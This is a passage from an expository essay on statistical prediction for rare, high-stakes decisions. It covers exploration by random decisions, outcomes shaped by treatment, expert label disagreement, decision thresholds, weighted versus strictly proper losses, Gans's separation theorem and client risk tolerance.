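Random lending can be cheap. If a repaid loan earns 0.3 units and a default loses 0.7, the bank breaks even when 70 per cent of loans are repaid. The 250 random loans in the table would lose about 22 units, compared with a profit of 1,000 on the high scorers. Two such rounds would give the bank about 300 outcomes for the middle group, roughly enough to establish that its repayment rate is above 70 per cent. Lending to the whole group would then earn an extra 150 units for every 10,000 applications.

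Random decisions are much harder to defend when the stakes are high. Kilbertus and colleagues reject complete randomisation as unacceptable or unethical, because it would mean "releasing defendants by a coin flip", and they say that criminal justice calls for a wider discussion of the ethics. Even with a small random element, two defendants with the same record could be treated differently by chance alone, and anyone attacked by a defendant released at random would never have agreed to be part of an experiment. But a court that always follows its model may go on detaining people who would have done no harm, and there will never be a record of the mistake.

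How strong the objection is depends on what people receive by chance. Randomly scanning one in 20 of the patients a model would pass over costs money and produces some false alarms, while randomly withholding an effective treatment from one in 20 of those who need it could kill some of them.

This remedy works less well for rare cases, even where it is ethically acceptable. A type of applicant that makes up one in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a million applications. If the bank accepted each with a probability of 1 in 20, it would have only a 40 per cent chance of seeing even one outcome. The defect disappears when the outcome is recorded for everyone, however rare the event. For example, Foo and Chang's model predicted infant deaths from US birth records, and a baby's death is registered whether or not a doctor had referred the child.

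### Outcomes shaped by past decisions

Complete records can still mislead if past decisions changed the outcomes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) discusses a model of pneumonia deaths in which asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk. Doctors knew that asthmatics with pneumonia were in danger and treated them intensively, so they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged patients who needed that treatment.

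Suppose that pneumonia kills 15 per cent of asthmatics without intensive care, 5 per cent of asthmatics with it and 10 per cent of other patients. If nine in ten asthmatics receive intensive care, 6 per cent of asthmatics overall die. A model that gives asthmatics a 6 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records, but it understates their risk without intensive care by a factor of two and a half.

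Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency. Let X be what the records show about a patient, Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome the patient would have without treatment. Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome of similar patients under whatever treatment they received. Someone deciding who needs treatment has to know E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if none of those patients were treated.

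The simplest remedy is to train the model only on untreated patients. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and if some patients of every kind went untreated. The first condition often fails, because doctors respond to how ill a patient looks even when nobody writes it down. If they withheld intensive care only from asthmatics who looked well, the death rate among those patients would be below the 15 per cent for asthmatics in general.

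Language models now write such analyses on request, and Zhang and Coston tested whether the models' answers address the problem. The study used 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and three settings: calls to a child-welfare hotline, enrolment in care management, and job training. Each request described the task, explained the dataset's columns, gave ten example rows, and asked for code to build a prediction model. Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of the request, with different amounts of guidance, and ran each version 30 times per dataset on each model, for a total of 9,240 answers.

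The table gives the share of answers whose code used an accepted method to estimate the outcome without intervention. The "practical context" version described how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, but did not state what to estimate.

| Models | Guidance in the request | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tested in August 2026 | None | 0% | 0% | 20% |
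| | Practical context | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| | Target, assumption and method | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Five newer models, September 2026 | None | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| | Practical context | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Target, assumption and method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models could write the right code when given a plain description of the setting. Without that description, they often mentioned the problem but wrote code that ignored it. This happened in 86 of their 150 child-welfare answers, although 63 of the 86 warned that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention. Users may not be careful enough to act on such a warning. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

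The models also often failed to state assumptions. When told to train only on untreated cases, the newer models named an assumption behind the method in 21 per cent of their correct answers, and the older ones in 2 per cent. An analyst who does not know the assumption cannot check whether it holds.

The employment data are famous among researchers who study cause and effect, so the models' training data may have included the right approach. In the health-care data, fewer than 1 per cent of the records were of enrolled patients, so leaving them in would probably change most predictions little. The child-welfare result is more worrying, though the records were synthetic. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models under test, scored all the answers. Its verdict on the code matched an author's in 104 of the 105 answers in the main check on the newer models.

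Decision dependency is worse in rare cases when doctors recognise the danger and nearly always act on it. If a hospital has seen 20 patients of a rare type and treated 18 of them, learning only from untreated patients leaves two cases, or none if it treated all 20. The problem does not arise when a rare condition went unrecognised and untreated, because the records show what happens without treatment.

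### When experts disagree

The label on a medical image is usually someone's opinion. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a test treats the majority opinion of several experts as the truth. If five radiologists split three to two over an image, another radiologist with the same training can be expected to agree with the majority about 60 per cent of the time. That radiologist would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 such images. If nine in ten experts agreed on each image, the chance would be 99 per cent.

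A coin flip would score about 50 per cent on both disputed images and the others, so it looks only a little worse than a radiologist on the disputed ones and far worse on the rest. When only two experts label an image and they disagree, a coin flip always matches one of them.

Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. They grouped the images by how the five had voted and compared the F1 scores of several general-purpose models with those of three other radiologists. These are the scores for Gemini 3, a Google model, on two findings. "All" also includes the images with a vote of four to one.

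| Finding | Vote | Images | Gemini 3 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 to 2 | 142 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| | 5 to 0 | 162 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| | All | 500 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Devices such as tubes and pacemakers | 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| | 5 to 0 | 345 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| | All | 500 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Results on the unanimous images suggest that Gemini 3 does not match a radiologist at detecting an enlarged heart, although its overall scores could support the claim that it does. Only six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart. Gemini 3 found four of them and wrongly reported an enlarged heart in about 13 others, so a few different answers would have changed its score considerably. The result for devices is firmer, because about 158 of the unanimous images showed one. Gemini 3 did far worse than the radiologists at detecting devices where the right answer was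 clear, and slightly better where it was not. Newer models may have closed the gap, but overall scores are a poor way to check because they combine clear and unclear cases.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement whenever overall scores fall below about 80 per cent. This is sensible, although a unanimous panel can also be wrong. For questions of fact, a biopsy or a later scan is better evidence than another vote. (Disagreement about what counts as a good outcome is different, since no further test would settle it.)

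Their second dataset is much larger but is weaker evidence of how the model compares with doctors. It contains 201,079 breast-screening examinations from Germany. Two doctors read each one independently, and a third opinion settled any disagreement. Where the two had agreed, the AI system matched their verdict 58 per cent of the time. The "human" comparison was bound to score 100 per cent, because it was a doctor's label drawn at random from the ones that had defined the right answer. The test also counted the AI system as wrong if it flagged a cancer that both doctors had missed.

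Experts disagreed on only 8 per cent of the examinations in the German data, but these included about 40 per cent of the examinations finally judged suspicious. A developer who discarded every disputed examination to get cleaner labels would lose about 40 per cent of the rare cases the system is supposed to find.

Disagreement between experts also damages test scores more when a disease is rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and that an expert disagrees with the majority on one image in ten, whether or not the disease is present. Only 8 per cent of that expert's positive findings would match the majority, and a mediocre model could score equally well. In practice, experts probably agree more often about healthy patients, which would make the effect smaller.

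Whether experts agree on a finding does not depend only on how rare it is. By majority vote, 30 per cent of the 500 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, but all five radiologists agreed on only 4 per cent of those. They were unanimous on about 60 per cent of the images with a device, which is easier to see. At this rate, collecting 100 X-rays in which all five saw an enlarged heart would take about 8,300 images and 42,000 separate readings. A condition that is both rare and hard to see would require far more.

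## From a predicted probability to a decision

The third premise is that training minimises something other than what the client wants. Someone still has to turn the model's probability into a decision, and they can take into account how serious each kind of error would be at that point. If nothing is lost by waiting until then, the training loss does not need to match what the client wants.

### The decision threshold

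Suppose that a patient has a probability q of being ill and a doctor must decide whether to treat. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), the harm of treating someone healthy. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss (a false negative), the harm of leaving an ill person untreated. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, and not treating has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Treating is better when the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to

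q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad, 10 per cent if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Because only the ratio matters, people can set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, without putting a price on a life.

The harm of a miss is what the patient loses by going untreated, so it depends on the treatment as well as the disease. If the treatment does nothing for people who are ill, a miss does no harm and the threshold is 100 per cent. Even for the same disease, the threshold can be far lower for a cheap second scan than for surgery.

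Doctors already use thresholds of this kind. UK guidelines recommend considering statins when a person's risk of cardiovascular disease is 10 per cent or more. *Tailored Bayes* (Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues, 2021) bases a threshold on the practice of a breast cancer unit in Cambridge, which discusses chemotherapy if it would cut a patient's ten-year risk of death by 3 to 5 percentage points and recommends it above that. If chemotherapy removes 22 per cent of a patient's risk, the risk without it must be about 14 per cent for a reduction of 3 points and 23 per cent for a reduction of 5.

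The formula minimises average cost, so it suits a client who cares only about the average. (A risk-averse client may need a different rule, as the next section explains.)

### Why a low threshold is demanding

With a treatment threshold of 1 per cent, the model has to distinguish a patient with a 0.5 per cent risk from one with a 2 per cent risk. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 99, sending home the patient with the 2 per cent risk has an expected harm of 1.98 units, against 0.98 for treating. For the patient with the 0.5 per cent risk, treating has an expected harm of 0.995 units, against 0.495 for not treating. An error of 1.5 percentage points therefore reverses the decision, though it would rarely matter with a threshold of 50 per cent.

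Data are also least informative when risks are low. Among 200 patients who each have a 0.5 per cent risk, one illness is expected, but there is a 26 per cent chance of two or more. Among 200 with a 2 per cent risk, four are expected, but there is a 9 per cent chance of one or none. Risks of 40 and 60 per cent are much easier to tell apart, because groups of this size would have about 80 and 120 illnesses.

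The threshold falls as misses become more serious, so the decision depends more on small probabilities that the data can barely distinguish. The formula is correct at any threshold, but it needs a good estimate of q.

### Two places to put the costs

A developer can build the costs into the training loss, or train for accurate probabilities and apply the costs afterwards.

The second design needs a strictly proper loss function, meaning one whose expected value, for every true probability q, is lowest only when the model's predicted probability p equals q. Log loss is strictly proper. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which has zero slope only at p = q. The Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is also strictly proper.

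Strictly proper losses still differ in which errors they penalise most. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) uses the standard result that such a loss is a weighted sum of the costs of bad decisions at every possible threshold. The Brier loss weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives threshold t a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)], which is 101 at 1 per cent and 4 at 50 per cent. A small error around 1 per cent therefore counts about 25 times as much as one of the same size around 50 per cent. This makes log loss a better match for a client with a very low threshold than one would expect of a loss chosen without regard to the client's costs.

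The first design usually multiplies the loss on each ill patient by a weight w1 and the loss on each healthy patient by a weight w0. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer sets w1 at 99 times w0. The weighted loss is no longer strictly proper. The output that minimises it is

w1·q / (w1·q + w0·(1 − q)).

| True probability | Best output with weights of 99 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% |
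| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

A weighted model with the usual cut-off of 50 per cent therefore makes the same decisions as an unweighted model with a cut-off of 1 per cent, if both have learned the true probabilities. The weighted outputs are not probabilities of illness, so a doctor who took an output of 67 per cent literally would overestimate the patient's risk more than thirtyfold. Someone who knows the weights can convert the outputs back to probabilities.

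Developers often choose weighted training because it seems natural to train a model on the goal it will serve. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives this reason: it evaluates classifiers by the cost of their errors, so training on those costs should improve the result. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives each failure a weight of 1 + λc, where c is the cost of its consequences and λ sets how much those costs matter. With λ at 0.5, a collision with a cost of 20 would have a weight of 11, and a delay with a cost of 1 would have a weight of 1.5. The paper acknowledges that predictions of low-cost failures may get worse as λ rises.

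### Weighted training in an experiment

Autor and colleagues tested whether training a network with the client's weighting of errors serves the client better. They used the same archive of chest X-rays as Holste and colleagues, kept the 91,324 images with a single label, and trained a 121-layer network on 70 per cent of them. In each experiment they chose one disease and gave its images 99 times the weight of any others. They trained one version of the network with these weights and another with ordinary log loss, then adjusted the second version's probabilities with the formula above, extended to many classes. They repeated each experiment five times.

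They also ran the comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, using a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, with 86 million parameters. They emphasised the class that was hardest for the network to classify, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

The table gives averages over the five runs. Weighted training minimises the weighted loss, so lower is better. The score for correct answers counts each correct classification by its weight, so higher is better.

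| Emphasised class | Share of images | Weighted loss: trained with weights | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Correct answers: trained with weights | Correct answers: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
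| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

The network trained without the weights did better on the weighted loss in every case. For every class except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of the network trained with the weights. The differences in classifications were smaller, and there were none for two of the diseases. This is expected, because a better probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold.

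Another chest X-ray experiment tested a common remedy for imbalance, giving every class equal total weight during training. Adjusting after training again produced a lower weighted loss, 0.696 against 0.723. This is consistent with Holste and colleagues' success with equal weights, because they rebalanced only the network's last stage, which uses the features it has learned to choose a class.

The adjustment is essential. When Autor and colleagues did not adjust the unweighted network's probabilities, it did much worse on the weighted loss than the network trained with weights. A hospital that stopped using weights in training but kept the usual cut-off would be worse off than before.

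The pneumonia result has some limits. If the test images had the same share of pneumonia as the training images, only about 55 showed it, so a few images could noticeably change the score for correct answers. Autor and colleagues also took each run's best result on the test images, which inflates both methods' scores. However, the adjusted network had the lower weighted loss after every pass through the training data, so the choice of stopping point does not explain its lead.

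### Why weighting might weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a loss function affects both how a model chooses an output given what it has learned and how much the model gains by learning more. Weights correct the choice of output but can distort the gain from learning.

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 20 per cent risk, and further training could split them equally into patients at 10 per cent and patients at 30 per cent. With ordinary log loss, the split would lower the group's average loss by 0.032. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02 (a ratio of 99 to 1, averaging 1), it would lower the loss by only 0.003, because the weighted model already outputs 96 per cent for the whole group and the split would only change this to 92 and 98 per cent. Weighted training therefore does little to make the model learn a distinction that matters to any client whose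 threshold lies between 10 and 30 per cent.

But this does not fully explain the result at a threshold of 1 per cent. Dividing a group with a 1 per cent risk into subgroups with risks of 0.5 and 1.5 per cent reduces ordinary log loss by 0.0013 and weighted log loss by 0.0014. Weighting weakens the incentive to distinguish high risks from moderate ones but barely changes it near the client's threshold. Autor and colleagues note that weighting strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities.

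Noise is another possible explanation. About 190 of the training images, or 0.3 per cent, showed pneumonia. Giving each a weight of 99 raised their share of the total weight to 23 per cent, so their peculiarities had a large influence. The weights would also multiply the effect of any errors in their labels. One healthy patient wrongly labelled as having pneumonia would count as much as 99 correctly labelled patients without it.

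Autor and colleagues consider a version of this explanation, based on the textbook result that unnecessary weights make estimates less precise. They object that, if it were right, the unweighted network should have done better even without adjustment, and it did not. This objection is not decisive, because the unweighted network's probabilities are fitted to a different loss. Without adjustment, they would score badly on the weighted loss however much the network had learned. Both explanations may be partly right, and either gives a developer the same reason to avoid heavy weights.

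Earlier experiments found less difference between the two designs. According to Autor and colleagues, Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded in 2022 that including the costs somewhere in the decision process matters more than whether they enter at training or at classification. Three of the four chest X-ray researchers had also tested pneumonia as a yes-or-no question, and found a statistically significant but small effect in the same direction. They suspect that the damage grows with the number of classes.

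### Gans's separation theorem

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) asks when it is best to train a model without regard to how bad each kind of error is. Gans treats a trained model as a way of separating patients by risk. If 0.8 per cent of patients are ill, an uninformative model gives every patient a probability of 0.8 per cent, while a perfect model gives each patient either 0 or 100 per cent. Training spreads the probabilities out until the reduction in loss no longer justifies the difficulty of learning more, which may come from limited data, limited computing time or penalties on complex models.

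Under certain conditions, weighting the loss reduces the model's reward for assigning different probabilities to different patients. Its probabilities, once converted back to undo the weighting, then lie closer to the average. This can make decisions worse but not better, because the decision-maker could always have ignored the extra detail in a more informative model.

For example, suppose eight of 1,000 patients are ill, and the doctor treats anyone whose predicted risk is at least 1 per cent. That threshold implies that a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. An unweighted model predicts a risk of 0.2 per cent for half the patients and 1.4 per cent for the other half. The doctor treats the second half, which causes 493 false alarms and one miss, for a total harm of 592 units. A weighted model learns less and predicts 0.7 per cent for one half and 0.9 per cent for the other.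 The doctor treats nobody and misses all eight ill patients, for a total harm of 792 units. Changing the threshold afterwards cannot restore distinctions that the model did not learn.

Gans's separation theorem generalises this. For a yes-or-no outcome, a model trained on a strictly proper loss is at least as good as one trained on a weighted loss, however the client weighs misses against false alarms, provided that the client applies that weighting correctly afterwards. This is especially useful when several clients share a model or when one client's priorities change. If a hospital decides that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 99 times, it can raise its threshold from 1 to 2 per cent without retraining the model.

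For weighted log loss, Gans proves that weighting reduces the reward for spreading patients out at every probability only if neither weight exceeds 1. Weights of 1 and 1/99 meet this condition, but weights of 99 and 1 do not, although both pairs lead to the same ideal outputs. The scale matters because it changes the strength of the loss relative to the difficulty of learning. When a weight exceeds 1, the theorem doesn't guarantee the reduction, and weighting may even lead the model to learn more.

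Autor and colleagues scaled their weights so that a model that used only the frequency of each class would have the same loss with or without the weights. This scaling makes the weight on the emphasised class greater than 1, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiments that Gans uses it to explain.

The theorem also assumes that one of the two trained models is more informative than the other at every level of risk. This assumption would fail if a weighted model were better at separating low risks but worse at separating high ones, and a client with a very low threshold might then prefer the weighted model. Gans presents the assumption as a substantive restriction that is reasonable when a single factor, such as training time, determines how much a model learns.

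### When users cannot apply the threshold

The separation theorem assumes that people use probabilities correctly and without effort, but they often don't. Gans cites an experiment in which radiologists overrode confident predictions in favour of their own less accurate judgements, even though they had been told that the system was well calibrated.

To allow for this, Gans also counts the attention a prediction requires, which rises with the amount of information it contains. The user can ignore the system or spend that attention and act on its output. Weighted training is then better if the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses. In the example above, the unweighted model prevented 200 more units of harm per 1,000 patients. If interpreting its more detailed output took doctors more than 200 extra units of effort, the weighted model would be better. A busy doctor might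 also ignore a complicated system but use a simple one.

The reversal depends on users having to accept the model's output unchanged. A developer could train the model without weighting and then display only "refer" or "do not refer", calculated from the hospital's own threshold. As Gans acknowledges, this would keep the information without requiring the doctor to do the arithmetic. The result is therefore mainly an argument for better displays, and supports weighted training only when nobody can change what the user sees.

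### Feedback training as built-in preferences

Gans applies the same reasoning to training language models on people's choices between answers, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A common version rewards the model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(original probability) × exp(score / λ),

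where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that two answers to a medical question start out equally likely and score 0.8 and 0.6. With λ at 0.1, the first becomes about seven times as likely as the second. With λ at 0.02, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

Gans proves that this is an improvement if the scores reflect what every user wants. But the second answer may be the right one for an unusual patient, and after strong feedback training the model will almost never give it. Gans also proves that when users differ and λ is small enough, such a model does worse on average than a system that keeps every possible answer available and picks the best one once the user's preferences are known. The developers have in effect decided for everyone how bad each kind of error is. A smaller λ also makes the model favour any irrelevant features that the scores happen to reward.

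These results are theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments. Gans also compares feedback training with an idealised alternative. A real system can sample only a few answers before it must reply, and these may not include a good one for an unusual patient. Gans accepts that feedback training can be better when searching through many answers is too slow or expensive. The argument applies more directly in practice to the filters that many developers place around a language model to estimate whether an answer is acceptable. A developer can train such a filter to give accurate probabilities, then set separate thresholds for showing an answer, refusing, or passing the question to a person.

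### The case for training on costs

Karapanagiotis and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Autor and colleagues. They argue that applying a threshold afterwards is best if the model's probabilities are right, but in practice the model may be too simple to be right everywhere. It should then be most accurate near the threshold, because errors elsewhere seldom change a decision.

The Tailored Bayes method first makes a rough estimate, r, of each patient's risk. It then fits a second model in which each patient has a weight of exp(−λ(r − t)²), where t is the threshold and λ controls how quickly the weight falls as r moves away from t. With t at 15 per cent and λ at 10, a patient whose estimated risk is 15 per cent has a weight of 1, and a patient at 65 per cent has a weight of 0.08.

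They used the method to predict death within ten years of a breast cancer diagnosis, fitting models to 4,718 UK patients and testing them on 3,810 others. They measured net benefit, which counts the patients correctly treated and subtracts a penalty for each one treated unnecessarily. At a threshold of 15 per cent, the tailored model's gain over a standard model was equivalent to 3.6 more correctly treated patients per 1,000 with no increase in unnecessary treatment, or about 20 fewer unnecessary treatments per 1,000 with no loss of correct treatment. In a second test, on 9,031 heart-valve patients, the tailored model beat the standard one at a threshold of 10 per cent but not at 20 per cent.

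To simulate poor labelling, the researchers mislabelled some high-risk patients as not having the outcome. With 5 per cent of the data corrupted, the standard model already did poorly at thresholds above 50 per cent. With up to 15 per cent corrupted, the tailored model stayed close to the best possible result at thresholds below 50 per cent, presumably because the false labels belonged to patients far from those thresholds. When no data were corrupted and the model had the right form, the standard method was optimal.

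These findings conflict less with those of Autor and colleagues than they seem to. The chest X-ray experiments used the labels to give ill patients more weight, which shifts the ideal output away from the true probability. Tailored Bayes weights patients by their estimated risk. Ill and healthy patients with the same recorded characteristics therefore get equal weight, so the ideal output is still the true probability. The weights only determine which levels of risk the model should fit best when it cannot fit them all well.

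Sharma's method has a similar aim. It keeps the loss strictly proper but gives extra weight to the range of thresholds that clients are likely to use. Sharma compared it with log loss and the Brier loss on simulated data with three groups of clients, measuring the excess cost of decisions for the worst-served group. When the model had the right form, log loss did best, with an excess of 0.00027 against 0.00030 for the new method. When the model was too simple, the new method reduced the excess from 0.0177 to 0.0170, but the Brier loss did equally well. Using the too-simple model increased the excess cost about sixtyfold, while changing the loss reduced it by only about 4 per cent. The paper is a preprint written with considerable help from AI tools, so its mathematics needs independent checking.

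Other methods go further and train directly for decision quality, using a measure of how bad the resulting decision is as the training loss. This is often called decision-focused learning or "predict and optimise". A small change in a probability usually leaves the decision, and therefore the loss, unchanged, which gives training no direction in which to improve. Developers get round this by replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth approximation. The approach makes most sense when the decision is fixed in advance and more complicated than a threshold, such as dividing ambulances between districts. However, a change in how the client weighs different outcomes may require a new model.

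*Thumb on the Scale* (2025), a theoretical paper, suggests that the best choice also depends on how much the classes overlap. It analyses retraining a network's last layer and measures the error rate on whichever class fares worse. Weighted training does better than unweighted training when the classes are only mildly separated, but worse when they are far apart. However, the unweighted model keeps a boundary that favours the common class, so the comparison does not show whether weighting would beat moving the boundary after training.

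### What the dispute turns on, and the evidence on rare classes

Whether it helps to concentrate training on the client's threshold depends largely on what limits the model. It can help if the model is too simple to represent the true risks, as a standard regression may be. It is less necessary for a large network, which can represent far more complicated patterns, and putting heavy weights on a few images may do more harm than good. But with very few examples of a disease, even a large network may be unable to learn every distinction, and none of these studies establishes which ones it should give up.

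The choice also depends on who will use the model. A single hospital with a fixed threshold can use a model built around that threshold. A developer who sells to many hospitals, or who expects the consequences of errors to change, has good reason to supply accurate probabilities and let each hospital set its own threshold.

Only Autor and colleagues tested a truly rare class, pneumonia, which made up 0.3 per cent of their images. Adjusting afterwards helped more with pneumonia than with any other chest disease they tested. That is useful evidence, but they had about 190 training images of pneumonia, far more than the archive's seven images of pneumomediastinum. They also scored both methods against the archive's own labels, so the experiment cannot show which method would find more patients who were actually ill.

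Karapanagiotis and colleagues tested no threshold below 10 per cent, and their weighting formula would have little effect at a threshold of 1 per cent. With λ at 10, patients with risks of 0.1 and 3 per cent would both have weights above 0.99. A much larger λ would make their weights differ more, but the weights would then depend heavily on a first estimate of risk, which is least reliable when risks are this small. Sharma states that the simulations provide no evidence about imbalanced classes.

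The third premise is therefore a weak objection by itself when the decision is yes or no and people agree how bad each kind of error is. A hospital does not need to train the model to weigh errors by their harm, because it can apply its own weights to the probabilities afterwards, and in the best available test this worked better. It does need accurate probabilities near the threshold at which it acts, and a model can get these wrong even if it is well calibrated overall. For a rare and dangerous disease, they are probabilities of around 1 per cent, estimated from few examples with doubtful labels.

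## The client's risk tolerance

The decision threshold balances false alarms against misses by the average harm each does. An average is a good guide for an insurer that makes thousands of similar decisions, because its good and bad results largely even out, but it can be a poor guide for someone who decides once and must live with the result.

### A settlement offer

Suppose a claimant with 50,000 in savings receives an offer of 60,000 to settle a lawsuit. At trial, the claimant has an even chance of gaining 150,000 or losing 20,000. The mean result of a trial is 0.5 × 150,000 − 0.5 × 20,000 = 65,000, which is 5,000 more than the offer.

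A system that predicts the result of each option and recommends the one with the higher prediction will recommend a trial. Systems that predict amounts are usually trained to minimise the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, and the prediction that does this is the mean outcome. Reinforcement learning that rewards a system for money won also maximises the mean amount won. Such systems act as if their client were risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a gamble and a sure amount equal to the gamble's mean.

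Most people are not risk-neutral when the stakes are large. Economists usually represent this with a utility function u, which gives a value to each level of wealth. The expected utility of a choice is the average of these values, weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u(w₁) + … + pₙu(wₙ).

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) gives the usual reason for working with utility, which is that people feel the first million euros adds more than the second. Under logarithmic utility, a common choice, doubling a person's wealth adds the same amount of utility whatever they started with.

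The client would end up with 200,000 after winning and 30,000 after losing. With logarithmic utility, this gamble is as good as having √(200,000 × 30,000), or about 77,500, for certain. The trial is therefore worth a sure gain of about 27,500, its certainty equivalent. The offer is more than twice that, so the client should settle. A client with the same utility function and more than 660,000 in savings should go to trial.

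This client needs a system that outputs the probability of winning. An output of only "65,000" doesn't show the risk, because a guaranteed gain of 65,000 would produce the same output. The trial is the better choice if the probability of winning is above 47 per cent when outcomes are measured in money, or above 68 per cent when they are measured in logarithmic utility. The remedy from the last section therefore still works, provided that someone measures the harm from each error in utility. If damages could be anything from nothing to several million, though, the system would have to predict the whole range of outcomes, which takes more data than predicting a mean.

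Even the probability of winning is hard to learn from court records. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes a standard model in which a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the claimant's chances differ by more than the savings from settling. Such a gap is most likely in close cases, so the cases with verdicts are an unrepresentative sample of disputes.

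### Looking at the worst outcomes

A client can also express caution through conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes. The client chooses what share of all outcomes to include. Over the worst 10 per cent, a trial loses the client 20,000 on average, while the settlement gains them 60,000. The trial has the higher average only if the client includes more than about 94 per cent of outcomes.

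This measure is hard to estimate because it depends on the part of the data with the fewest observations. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 disputes cost the client 1,000 each and the other costs 1,000,000. The mean cost is 1,999, and the average of the worst 1 per cent is 100,900. A sample of 1,000 past disputes has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of the 1,000,000 disputes. An analyst with such a sample would estimate both figures at 1,000, which is about half the true mean and about a hundredth of the true average of the worst 1 per cent.

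Expected utility has the same weakness in a milder form. If the claimant's trial also had a 1 per cent chance of leaving them with 1,000 instead of 30,000, its mean would fall by only 290, but its certainty equivalent would fall by about 2,600. A cautious client needs better information about rare outcomes than a risk-neutral one does.

Developers can build a similar caution into training by giving more weight to examples with high losses. *Tilted empirical risk minimization* (Li, 2021) describes a version with an adjustable setting, t. When t is zero, training minimises the average loss as usual. As t rises, training comes closer to minimising the single worst loss, while negative values make it ignore outliers. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(t × loss). With 99 examples at a loss of 0.1 and one at 4.6, the high-loss example has 1 per cent of the weight when t is 0 and 48 per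 cent when t is 1. A developer may want this if that example is a case of a rare disease. But a mislabelled healthy patient with the same loss would get the same weight, and the developer could not tell the two apart from the loss alone.

### Human-aligned risk minimisation

Expected utility is a standard for consistent choice, whereas cumulative prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes how people actually choose. People tend to avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses, and they treat small probabilities as larger than they are. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021), people prefer a sure $500 to a 10 per cent chance of $5,000, but they prefer the gamble when the same amounts are losses.

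Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar (2019), in *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, proposed training models to minimise a measure based on this theory instead of the average loss. The measure gives extreme losses more weight than the average does, and middling losses less. For example, the worst 1 per cent of losses might count as 5 per cent, which should help with rare cases that a model gets badly wrong.

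They also suggested that the method might make models fairer. According to a summary of the reviews published by the conference NeurIPS (2019), several reviewers could not see why it would. Holland and Tanabe credit the paper as the first to consider training on such measures, but note that it studied only special cases, and only experimentally.

The method is also a doubtful way to serve an individual client. It adjusts for the spread of losses across training examples, which are other people's cases, while the claimant is worried about the spread of their own possible outcomes. And it copies some habits that a client might not want an adviser to share. A claimant who thinks of the 150,000 as already theirs will see the settlement as a sure loss of 90,000 and may gamble on a trial to avoid it, even though the amounts haven't changed.

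### Learning tolerance from past choices

A system could instead try to infer a client's tolerance from decisions the client has already made. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that difficult decisions are more useful for this than easy ones. For example, an official's decision about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test reveals a good deal about how the official weighs public health against freedom. The decision would reveal nothing about this if the traveller had a perfectly accurate negative test, because nobody would quarantine them.

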